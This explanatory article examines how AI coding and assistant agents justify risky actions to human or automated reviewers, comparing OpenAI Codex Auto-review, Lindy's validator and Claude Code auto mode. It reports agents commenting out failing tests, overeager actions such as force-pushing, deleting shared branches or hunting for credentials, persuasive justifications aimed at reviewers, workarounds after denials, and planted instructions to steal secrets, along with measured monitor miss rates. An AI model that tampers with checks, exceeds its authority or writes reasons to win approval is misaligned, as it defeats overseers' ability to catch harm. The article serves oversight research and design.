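# Declared plans and action justifications: how AI agents can make safe behaviour easy to verify

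## What a reviewer has to decide and what a declaration adds

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly proposes an action, sees the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, run servers, issue refunds and change records, and a single wrong action can delete data or move money before anyone notices. Declared plans and action justifications are statements an agent makes to whoever checks its actions, explaining what it intends to do, why a risky step is necessary, or what it has done. They are meant to let a reviewer clear safe behaviour quickly and spend the time saved on the rest.

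A tool call is a single action that the agent requests, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The harness is the software around the model that executes each call and returns the result, and it can also refuse or record the call. Many harnesses run calls inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. The reviewer is the person or automated system that judges whether an action is acceptable, before or after it runs.

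### One command in a test file

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test suite pass. (A test suite is a set of small programs that check whether the main code does what it should.) The agent runs a one-line shell command that puts a comment mark in front of line 22 of the test file, then runs the tests. Computers skip commented lines, so the tests no longer check whatever line 22 used to check.

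An agent that disables a test may be running an ordinary experiment. Programmers looking for a fault often switch off one check to see whether the others pass, then switch it back on. The agent may also be hiding a failure, so that the test suite passes while the code is still broken and the user finds out later. The command is the same in both cases. A sandbox doesn't help, because the test file is inside the project, where the agent needs to be able to write.

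An edit to a test file is not suspicious in itself. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a comparison of four coding agents, found such edits in 445 of 504 steps, which is expected when the task asks for new tests. A search for tampering found no added skip markers (tags that make the test runner skip a test) and no case where the agent's version of the tests passed while the original tests failed. A rule that flagged every edit to a test file would have flagged 88% of those steps, and most of the flags would have been false alarms.

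A reviewer who knows the purpose of a step must still decide whether the user authorised it. In one exchange in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a release owner presses Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to approve switching off a test that is holding up a release. The model's instructions forbid changes to tests. It refuses to disable the whole test, but then approves a change that comments out only the failing line. Judged by the edit alone, this seems a sensible compromise, and it might have been the right answer under other instructions.

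*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of fifty scenarios. Each scenario places the same operation, with the same amount and recipient, in four contexts, two that permit it and two that forbid it. For example, a refund is legitimate while a delegation is active but not after it has lapsed. A reviewer that looks only at the operation must therefore get half the contexts wrong. When reviewers also received the policy and the evidence, two of the eight automated configurations matched the expert labels on all 160 test cases, though the other six made errors. The information needed to decide whether an action is authorised therefore exists, but it isn't in the action itself, so someone has to give it to the reviewer.

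### Who declares what, and to whom

A declaration is anything the agent states about its own action for a reviewer. It can come at three moments.

A declared plan is a list of intended steps that the agent states before carrying out any of them. For the failing test suite, it might be: reproduce the failure, find the faulty function, correct it, rerun the tests. The edit to line 22 stands out against that plan because no step mentions changing a test. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, similarly recommends that agents confirm the goal and scope before starting a task, as well as ask for approval of individual actions along the way. However, nobody knows all the steps in advance. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) notes that a plan will always omit some tools needed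 for honest work, and that the agent may take the steps in a different order.

A justification is the agent's stated reason why a particular step is needed and permitted, for instance "switching off line 22 for one run to see whether the other tests pass". The reviewer receives it in time to refuse the step.

An action record is a structured log entry, written after the action, that holds the action, its context, its observed effects and any declaration the agent made about it. With a record of the whole session, a reviewer can see that line 22 was still switched off when the agent announced success. By then, however, it is too late to prevent the damage, and the reviewer can only undo it. Few people keep such records. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

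The reader of these declarations may be a person. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, and found that practitioners care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out later what happened. People know their own wishes better than any classifier does, but they are slow, and they pay less attention when most of what they approve is harmless. Users of Anthropic's coding agent accept 93% of the permission requests they see, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

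The alternative is an automated check, such as a fixed rule that matches the text of a command or a second language model that returns "allow" or "block". Such a check can cover every call and isn't subject to fatigue, but it has only the information the harness passes to it, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to judgement. When Jing and colleagues had one small model report its findings in a structured format, it returned no usable decision on 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. Each of those failures blocked the operation, so a simple count of prevented actions would have included it as a correct refusal.

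### Why false alarms dominate

Both kinds of reviewer make two types of error. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a reviewer flags or blocks, and the miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A common type of harmful action is the overeager action, which an agent takes in good faith towards the user's goal but which goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that ran into an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking.

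How much the two rates matter depends on how rare harm is. In an invented example, an agent carries out 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A reviewer catches 90% of the harmful actions (18) and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,980 (499). Of the 517 flagged actions, 18 are harmful, or about one in 29. If a person spends three minutes on each flag, the review takes about 26 hours.

Now suppose the agent declares its intentions, which clears up most of the misunderstandings and lowers the false alarm rate to 1%. About 100 harmless actions still trigger a flag, so 18 of about 118 flags are real, and the review takes 6 hours. But if convincing declarations also lead the reviewer to pass harmful actions, so that detection falls from 90% to 70%, six harmful actions get through instead of two.

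| Invented example | Flags | Real flags | Review time | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 517 | 18 | 26 hours | 2 |
| Declarations cut false alarms to 1% | 118 | 18 | 6 hours | 2 |
| The same, but detection falls to 70% | 114 | 14 | 6 hours | 6 |

The person who reads the flags would hardly notice the difference between the last two rows, because the workload is almost the same and the four extra misses are never flagged.

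A better detector would not have reduced the original reviewer's workload much either. If it had caught all 20 harmful actions with false alarms still at 5%, 20 of 519 flags would have been real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, of which 20 belonged to intrusions. Even if the software caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, only two thirds of its alarms would be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson believed that if few alarms were genuine, the officer in charge would quickly learn to ignore them all, even with time to investigate each one.

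His log records far outnumber an agent's actions, and real reviewers of agents can have a lower false alarm rate than the invented one. Anthropic reports that its automated reviewer had a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a miss rate of 17% on real overeager actions. In the example above, a reviewer with those rates would raise roughly 57 flags, 17 of them correct, and miss three or four harmful actions. The miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions.

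Lowering one of the two rates also tends to raise the other. Jing and colleagues added a second automated reviewer behind a strong first one and required both to approve an action before it ran. The second reviewer caught the first's only wrong approval among 448 forbidden requests, but it also rejected 171 of the 757 legitimate requests that the first had let through. A declaration might reduce false alarms without increasing wrong approvals, because it gives the reviewer new information instead of changing how strict the reviewer is.

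### Bare statements and checkable claims

Whether it does give new information is something one can put in a formula. Write the chance of harm as odds, the probability that the action is harmful divided by the probability that it is safe. Bayes' theorem then gives:

odds after the declaration = odds before × P(declaration | harmful) / P(declaration | safe)

The first probability is how often the agent would make this declaration if its action were harmful, and the second is how often it would make the same declaration if the action were safe. A ratio well below one should reassure the reviewer, a ratio well above one should worry them, and a ratio of one gives them no new information about whether the action is harmful. If the action has already been flagged, both probabilities should refer to flagged actions, since otherwise the reviewer counts the same evidence twice.

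The same rule applies to flags. In the invented example, the odds of harm start at 20 to 9,980. A flag multiplies them by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which gives 360 to 9,980, or 18 to 499, as before.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents attach the sentence "this change is temporary and safe" to 95% of the harmless actions among the 517 flags and to 90% of the harmful ones. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.95. The sentence lowers the chance that a flagged action is harmful only from 3.5% to 3.3%, which is no reason to treat the action differently. A reviewer who accepted the sentence would clear 474 harmless actions and 16 of the 18 harmful ones.

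Suppose instead that the harness can test the statement. It compares the test file at the end of the task with the file at the start, and finds the file restored in 98% of the harmless cases and 10% of the harmful ones. The ratio is now about 0.1. A reviewer who clears every confirmed case has 26 flags left to read, 16 of them real. Clearing those cases still lets about two more harmful actions through, but the tradeoff is much better than when the statement could not be tested.

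A declaration can be a bare statement, which any agent can write whatever it is doing, or a checkable claim, which one can compare with evidence the agent did not write. A true declaration can still be a bare statement. In one run that Bobadilla and colleagues examined, an agent tampered with a test and gave the reason "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." This may well have been accurate, because the benchmark's designers had deliberately put wrong expectations into the tests. But an agent that behaved properly and reported the faulty test to the user would have written much the same thing.

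An experiment in which the agent declares nothing shows most clearly how much independent evidence can add. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, note that the same command can have different effects in different places. An instruction to clean up and rebuild a project deletes only temporary files in one workspace, but deletes the source code and its history in another where the clean-up script is written differently. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, records what changed, shows that record to a separate model, and rolls everything back if the model rejects the changes. They tested it on 102 tasks with a hidden danger, each paired with a safe version in which the request and the command were identical and only the code behind the command differed.

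Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of the safe twins, so a block from Caper multiplies the odds that a command is harmful by about 84. A competing reviewer that read only text blocked 8.8% of each, so its blocks leave those odds unchanged. Another comparison replaced the observed effects with effects that a model predicted from the command and the files it referred to. The reviewer then prevented harm about as well as it did with observed effects, but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so the predictions were not enough for it to recognize most of the safe commands. None of these tasks included an adversary that tries to detect the sandbox or delay its damage, and the method covers only effects that a sandbox can contain and reverse.

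The results for declarations themselves are less clear-cut. In *Intent Contracts*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 96 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or delete stored files, many with an ambiguous target. A smaller model reviewed each command. In one condition it saw only the user's words and the command. In the other it also saw a declaration containing the agent's stated goal and a word-for-word quotation from the user, which a program checked against the user's messages. The agent took unauthorised actions in 10 of the 96 runs without the declaration and in 2 with it.

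Part of that gain came from the agent doing less. It changed something in 20 runs under the first reviewer and in 9 under the second, and the number of unfinished tasks rose from 76 to 87. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each request to clarify one confusing term, the advantage shrank to 18 unauthorised runs with declarations against 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance. With the clarified requests, the reviewer that saw the declarations also let fewer tasks finish safely (19 against 32). In this set-up declarations increased refusals, the opposite of what their advocates hope for. This may be partly because the reviewer was instructed to decline whenever it could not tell what a command did.

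The quotation check was nearly perfect at catching invented permission but could not catch misread permission. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues added a request to the agent's copy of the user's message. The program rejected all 72 submissions that quoted the added sentence, because the user had never written it. But a genuine quotation such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx" passes the check whether or not the agent has picked the right jobs, and the reviewer could not look them up in the system. On the clarified requests, every unauthorised action involved a range of this kind. The ratio in the formula depends on whether the evidence concerns what distinguishes safe actions from harmful ones.

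### Friction and performative justification

Declarations have two drawbacks. The more visible one is friction. Declarations take extra time and text, and legitimate work stops when a declaration is missing or does not match. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, the median run took 25 seconds with no reviewer, 82 seconds with a reviewer who saw only the command, and 96 seconds with a reviewer who also saw the declaration, so most of the delay came from having a reviewer at all. A stricter design, in which the agent had no tools and a second model acted on its written requests, took 179 seconds. Blocking legitimate steps matters more than these delays, particularly in long tasks, where even a low rate of false blocks adds up.

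Wang and colleagues also tested an approach that might avoid the friction, which is to require declarations but read them only when something goes wrong. They told the agent to write down its intent before each command that changed anything, and warned it that someone would audit a sample. The agent took unauthorised actions in 10 of 96 runs, against 15 for the same agent without the rule, a difference too small to rule out chance. It also often ignored the rule, as a search found the required marker in only 14 of the 30 runs that changed something.

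The other drawback is performative justification, in which the agent's stated reason is written to satisfy the reviewer and does not reflect why the agent took the action. If reviewers reward certain phrases and agents learn which ones, those phrases become as common before harmful actions as before safe ones, and the ratio in the formula drifts towards one. The last row of the table describes a reviewer who keeps trusting them.

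The 70% in the example was only an assumption. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) offers one measurement of how readily reviewers fall for such reasons. Three language models judged code changes that had failed their tests, with or without the agent's final message describing its work. The message changed the rate of wrong acceptances by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. None of these changes was distinguishable from zero, and the data are consistent with an average increase of at most 1 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge. In the invented example, that would add less than one miss among the 20 harmful actions, whereas the assumed 70% added four. But these messages described finished code, and an agent that must give a reason before the harness will run its command has more to gain from a persuasive one.

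## OpenAI Codex: a one-sentence reason for leaving the sandbox

OpenAI's coding agent Codex must give a reason only when a command needs more access than its sandbox allows. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox on a user's own computer lets Codex read files, edit the project folder and run commands there, with the network switched off. Commands within those limits run immediately, without an explanation.

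### What a request contains

Suppose the tests fail because a package is missing, and installing it requires the network. The agent submits the command with a request for extra permission, as in this invented example:

```json
{
  "command": ["pip", "install", "freezegun"],
  "workdir": "/home/ana/billing",
  "timeout_ms": 120000,
  "sandbox_permissions": "require_escalated",
  "justification": "The tests import freezegun, which requirements-dev.txt lists but this machine lacks, and pip needs the network to download it."
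}
```

The field names come from the openai/codex repository, where OpenAI publishes the program's source code. OpenAI's *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead (#7750)* includes instructions for the agent to give a "short, 1 sentence explanation" and not to message the user before making the request, so the explanation has to fit in that sentence.

A reviewer can check both claims in the example's reason by looking for the package in the requirements file and for the import error in the test output. These checks matter because installing a package runs code written by strangers, and a misspelt name can fetch the wrong package.

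If the agent had written "I need escalated permissions to complete the user's task," it would only have repeated the field above, but the harness would have accepted that sentence too.

The instructions also tell the agent to ask before doing anything potentially destructive that the user did not request, such as deleting files. But the sandbox permits most deletions inside the project folder, so the agent asks there only if it recognises the danger itself.

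Some commands are allowed to run outside the sandbox without a request. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* gives an example rule that lets the agent view and list proposed code changes on GitHub. The rule also has a justification field, but a person writes one reason that covers every matching command.

### A second agent at the boundary

Until April 2026, a person had to answer every request to leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports from inside OpenAI that this led some users to weaken their own protection by switching to a mode with no sandbox or approving commands they did not understand. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python". One configuration file always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with all restrictions off.

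Auto-review, which OpenAI released that month, sends the request to a separate agent instead of a person. The sandbox itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what triggers a review:

- shell commands that request extra permission
- network connections that the sandbox has blocked
- edits outside the permitted folders
- calls to outside apps that need approval
- visits to a new website in the browser tool

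The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can inspect files without changing them, but OpenAI notes that it rarely does, so a claim about a requirements file may go unchecked even when the reviewer could check it.

The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale. In the early version in OpenAI's *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)* ("guardian" was the internal name for the reviewer), it also returned a risk level, a score from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence. The harness approved actions that scored below 80. Under the later policy, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them, but critical actions cannot. A high-risk action can go ahead only if the user has sufficiently authorised it and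 no rule forbids it.

The action does not run if the reviewer crashes, times out or returns something unreadable. After a timeout, the harness tells the agent that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

After a denial, the agent receives the rationale and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It may continue with a materially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row or ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can overrule a denial for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer still checks the retry, with the override as context, and can refuse again if the policy does not let users overrule that kind of denial.

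### How the reviewer treats the agent's reason

The reviewer reads the justification, though a code change in March 2026 restricted where it appears. When the sandbox causes a command to fail and the agent tries again, the harness can add a "retry reason" to the reviewer's input, such as "Sandbox blocked outbound network access." The retry reason records what the software detected. If the agent's justification appeared in the same place, the reviewer could mistake an argument for an observation.

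On 9 March, *guardian initial feedback / tweaks (#13897)* (Cunningham, 2026) stopped the harness from passing on the agent's justification as retry context. The justification stayed in the structured description of the action, next to the command and the working folder. OpenAI's code from that change makes the justification optional and omits the field when the agent doesn't give one. Only two of the six request types in that code have the field, and both are for shell commands. Requests to edit files, connect to a network address or use an outside app reach the reviewer without a justification.

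The reviewer's instructions also limit how much weight it should give the justification. The prompt in OpenAI's change tells the reviewer to treat the transcript, the retry reason and the planned action as untrusted evidence, and to ignore anything in them meant to force an approval. If the agent claims in its justification that the user agreed, the reviewer should check the user's messages for that agreement.

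That check requires a transcript, but in very long sessions the harness used to drop the entire conversation when the user's messages alone exceeded the space available (Lin, 2026, *fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget (#16956)*). For a shell command, the agent's justification would then have been the only account of the command's purpose that reached the reviewer. Lin's change of 7 April keeps a shortened transcript instead.

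Lin's example, a network request, still shows a retry reason that the harness wrote. Network requests have no justification field, so the example is consistent with the March arrangement but doesn't test it. OpenAI's documentation from May 2026 is also consistent with it, since it lists the exact approval request among what the reviewer sees. Through the spring of 2026, then, the agent's reason remained part of the review as an unverified claim, whereas Anthropic chose to remove all the agent's text from review. OpenAI may have changed the arrangement since.

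### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, who measured their own product, report that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their example of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have required 720 stops instead of 3, so the reduction in this example is 240-fold.

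| What OpenAI measured | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% | Sample of OpenAI's internal use, March 2026 |
| Overeager actions denied | 90.3% | Synthetic cases |
| Prompt injections denied (instructions planted in material the agent reads) | 99.3% | Synthetic cases of running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data |
| Harmful runs with at least one denied action | 96.1% | The hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark |

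When OpenAI adds destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt injection cases, detection falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved, so the 0.9% it denied is close to a false alarm rate. At that rate, 720 harmless requests would produce six or seven denials. The snapshot contains seven, so perhaps nearly all of them were false alarms. But users approve some commands without understanding them, so a few of the denials may have been correct. The post does not give the share that were.

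If the 90.3% held for real overeager actions, the odds that an action was harmful would be about 100 times higher once it had been denied. Even so, if one of the 720 requests were overeager (an invented rate), only about one denial in eight would be correct. That would be a poor ratio if a person had to read every denial, but the agent recovers from more than half of them by itself. The agent therefore does much of the extra work that false alarms create, which is a large part of how Auto-review saves human time.

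However, recovery doesn't prove safety. The alternative may be safer, or it may achieve the same result without triggering a review. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for attempts to game the reviewer and limit repeated denials partly for this reason. They also found, in tests by people and automated attackers, that the reviewer could be misled into approving commands.

The detection rates apply to real use only as far as the synthetic cases resemble real ones. Anthropic's 17% miss rate was measured on real overeager actions, so comparing the two results doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better. The reviewing model may also have changed since April, when it was GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), an unofficial blog post about Codex, reports that OpenAI was due to retire GPT-5.4 on 31 August for Codex users who log in through ChatGPT.

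None of these figures measures how much the justification helps. OpenAI's post compares Auto-review with manual approval, but not with the same reviewer without the agent's sentence. The reviewer might do just as well with only the command and the transcript.

### Lindy: an argument that the user gave permission

While Codex requires the agent to say why it needs access, Lindy, which sells AI assistants for email and calendars, requires its agent to show that the user authorised the action. Aziz (2026) describes the system in *AI Agent Guardrails*, a post on the company's blog that is partly marketing. During internal testing, the chief executive's AI assistant sent a dozen calendar invitations that he never requested. Instructing the agent not to act without permission helped only some of the time, and asking the user for confirmation every time made the product tiresome.

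Lindy's harness now adds a justification field to any tool whose use would affect someone outside the conversation. In the field's description, Lindy warns the agent that another AI will read the answer and reject the action if the reasoning is insufficient, and asks for specific quotations from the task history or from stored memories about the user. A second model, which Lindy calls the validator, then returns a decision, its reasoning, a confidence level and, after a rejection, a possible next step. In one case, the agent tried to delete something the user wanted to archive, and the validator blocked the deletion and suggested archiving instead.

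The validator's instructions say that "the justification is a claim, not evidence" and require a check against the task history. They also say that only the user can authorise an action, which addresses a mistake that Lindy had not expected. When a client wrote "Can you send me the report?", the agent quoted this genuine and reasonable request as permission to send the report, even though the request had not come from the user.

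The validator can judge what a quotation means as well as whether it exists, which the automated check that Wang and colleagues used could not do, but it can judge wrongly. Lindy's head of engineering doubted that a second call to much the same model, with the same information, would catch what the first had missed. The company answers that the validator has a narrower question to consider. The agent may quote stored memories, but at the time of the post the validator had access only to the current conversation, so it could not verify a standing permission from three months earlier.

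Aziz writes that the problem "went away" after Lindy introduced the validator, but gives no rates from real use. The test set has 60 cases, 33 that the validator should block and 27 that it should allow. Lindy runs it with three versions of the prompt on three sizes of model. The company tolerates no false positives (which here seems to mean wrong approvals) for payments and data theft, and accepts 75% accuracy for other actions. Blocking all 33 harmful cases would still be statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 9%. Since Lindy adds each new failure to the set, a good score mainly shows that the validator handles mistakes the company already knows about.

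### What the boundary leaves out

In OpenAI's snapshot, requiring a reason only when an action would leave the sandbox cuts the number of explanations the agent has to write by 93%. It also saves the reviewer from reading thousands of reasons for opening a file or running a test. This works well when an action is dangerous because of the access it involves, such as sending private data to a stranger's server or searching for passwords outside the project.

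The justification requirement doesn't stop the agent that comments out line 22 of a test file, because Codex makes that edit without a justification and Auto-review never checks it. An agent can also delete the wrong source files in the project folder without giving a reason. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hides its intentions can do harm inside the sandbox or write a request that looks innocent. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for this. Someone who reads the session logs afterwards may still find the edit to the test file.

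Lindy bases its boundary on people instead of files and networks, which leaves a different gap. It doesn't validate replies to the user, because it regards them as low-risk and checking them would slow the conversation. So if an assistant wrongly tells its user that it has paid an invoice, Lindy doesn't check the claim.

The user partly decides where the sandbox boundary lies. If too many ordinary actions need review, OpenAI advises adding narrow exceptions, such as one extra folder or the exact command that runs the tests. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" is much broader. It lets Codex run any Python script without asking for approval or giving a reason, and such a script can delete files, read passwords and contact any server.

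## Claude Code auto mode: a reviewer that never reads the agent's reasons

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also uses an automated reviewer, but it deliberately withholds the agent's explanations for its actions from that reviewer. This makes auto mode the strongest working example of approval without justifications.

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user for permission to run most commands or change files. Users who tired of this could set up a sandbox or turn off all the prompts, and Anthropic built auto mode mainly for those who had turned them off. Anthropic's incident log included one agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server, and another that copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

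The agents in these incidents were trying to help. Anthropic tuned the reviewer more for overeager actions and honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource was a test copy, than for agents with hostile aims. An overeager agent can justify its actions sincerely and sensibly, and its reasoning goes wrong only where it exceeds what the user authorised.

### Three tiers of permission

Claude Code sorts actions into three tiers, and only the third reaches the reviewer, which Anthropic calls the classifier.

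The first tier covers tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, and any narrow permissions the user has already set up. Broad permissions stop working when auto mode starts. If a user had allowed every command beginning with "python", as some Codex users did, those commands now go to the classifier.

The second tier is edits to files inside the project. These skip the classifier because the user can inspect and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.

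The third tier covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside apps and changes to files elsewhere on the computer. The agent that disabled line 22 of a test file used a shell command, so the classifier would check it, whereas the reviewer in Codex would not. The classifier might still allow the command. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the classifier blocks attempts to disable a test that guards security, such as one for access control, but by default it allows ordinary file operations inside the project.

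### What the classifier receives

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness strips out the agent's messages, its descriptions of those calls, and their results. In an invented example, a user asks the agent to tidy a pull request (a set of proposed changes to shared code), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy of the branch and can erase other people's work.

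| Part of the session | Does the classifier see it? |
|---|---|
| The user's message, "Clean up the PR" | Yes |
| The agent's message, "Only I have worked on this branch, so rewriting it is safe" | No |
| The agent's description of the command, "Tidy the history" | No |
| The command, `git push --force origin fix-login` | Yes |
| The output of an earlier command, which lists everyone who has worked on the branch | No |

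The classifier has to decide without seeing the agent's claim about the branch or the last row, which would show whether the claim is true. Some of the agent's wording may still reach the classifier, since a commit message or a comment in a script is part of the command.

Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what a command would really do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should evaluate the script's contents. It should also treat everything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and read "can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission. The first version had more than twenty rules for what to block, with a few exceptions. One exception covers installing packages that the project's own files already list, so an installation that needs a one-sentence reason in Codex can go ahead without one in Claude Code.

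The classifier works in two stages. It first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. As in Codex, a denied agent should look for a safer route. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

An agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent. The first agent's instructions then take the place of the user's messages, so anything the first agent asked for would look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions at delegation, while it can still compare them with what the user asked for.

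### Why Anthropic withholds the agent's reasons

Anthropic worries that the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision by writing, for example, that the user had already given implicit approval, or that the target certainly belongs to the agent.

Both are unsupported statements, and an agent that has misjudged its authority would make them about as readily before a harmful action as before a safe one. On this argument, letting a classifier read and weigh such reasons would only make it miss more harmful actions.

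The argument is weaker for claims that the classifier could check. If the agent wrote that the user had approved the action in the third message, the classifier could look at that message, but the evidence would then be the message itself, which the classifier already has.

Anthropic has a separate reason for removing tool results: planted instructions usually reach the agent through them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to some address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can still detect that the user did not ask for this. However, without tool results, it cannot trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

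In a test where Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier performed worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing to influence the decision.

This does not isolate the effect of justifications, because Anthropic added the agent's messages and tool results together. Tool results can run to thousands of lines and may have buried the relevant facts, while the messages may have done no harm or even helped. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to report results for each kind of text added alone. Remarks an agent makes while working also differ from reasons it writes for a reviewer.

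Another variant also removed the user's messages, leaving the classifier with only tool calls. It missed the fewest harmful actions of any variant, but it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for. Including the user's messages therefore reduces false alarms in this design.

Wu and colleagues found a different pattern on their tasks with dangers hidden in code. When an automated reviewer read the full dialogue instead of the command alone, harm fell from 44.1% to 17.6%, but the share of safe twins it wrongly blocked rose from 52.0% to 61.8%. The dialogue included the user's request and parts of the tool results, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the agent's reasons either.

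*Gaming the Judge* (2026) comes closer, finding that changing only an agent's stated reasoning made automated judges accept failed work more often. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, however, detected no effect from agents' final messages. Perhaps ordinary explanations do little harm but misleading ones do a lot. If so, the danger Anthropic describes would grow as agents learned what reviewers accept.

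Comparing Claude Code with Codex, whose reviewer reads a justification, cannot show whether a reviewer works better without the agent's reasons. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also reports that the same kind of attack succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against its latest models with no reviewer, so most of the difference must come from the models. Willison (2026), in a comment on his own blog under the same title, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation of the claims about planted instructions.

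### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic published its first measurements in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It can allow those actions but cannot flag others, so it can only raise the miss rate, not lower it.

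In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, the first stage alone would raise about 867 flags, 19 of them correct. With both stages, there would be 57 flags. The second stage removes roughly 400 false alarms for each harmful action it wrongly clears. At three minutes a flag, reviewing them would take about 3 hours instead of 43. In auto mode, the agent handles most denials itself, and a false alarm usually leads to one retry.

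The 17% is nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore omits harmful actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may well be worse at catching those.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous, such as a force-push or a deletion, but had wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, although the user had not mentioned force-pushing. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as approval of the new one.

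*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests for work on servers and other infrastructure. The user's aim was clear in each request, but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. In these sessions, 81.0% of the unauthorised actions went ahead. More than a third of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier. It reviewed the other 160, and allowed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

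The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block did not indicate whether the user had permitted the action. On Anthropic's own data, knowing that an action was blocked multiplies the odds that it is harmful by about 200. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and do not regard it as a contradiction. Ordinary sessions contain far more obviously fine actions. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had listed unclear user intent among the reasons a risky action might get through.

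### Whether quoting the user would help

If the classifier's main weakness is judging whether the user consented, a justification might help by pointing to the evidence of consent. The harness could make the agent quote the words that permit a risky action, and a program could confirm that the user wrote them, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

Having the agent quote the user would probably do nothing for the misses that Anthropic describes, or make them worse. The classifier already reads every user message, so a quotation adds no evidence and can only draw attention to part of what the user wrote. In these cases the classifier had already found "Clean up the PR" and accepted it too easily, so an agent that accurately quoted the phrase would encourage the same mistake.

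A quotation is more useful when the user gave permission long ago and the classifier overlooks it. It would then prevent a false alarm, but auto mode already raises few of those on ordinary work. Even if quotations eliminated all 40 false alarms in 10,000 harmless actions, the agent would avoid only about 40 retries, and a single extra harmful action could easily cancel out that benefit.

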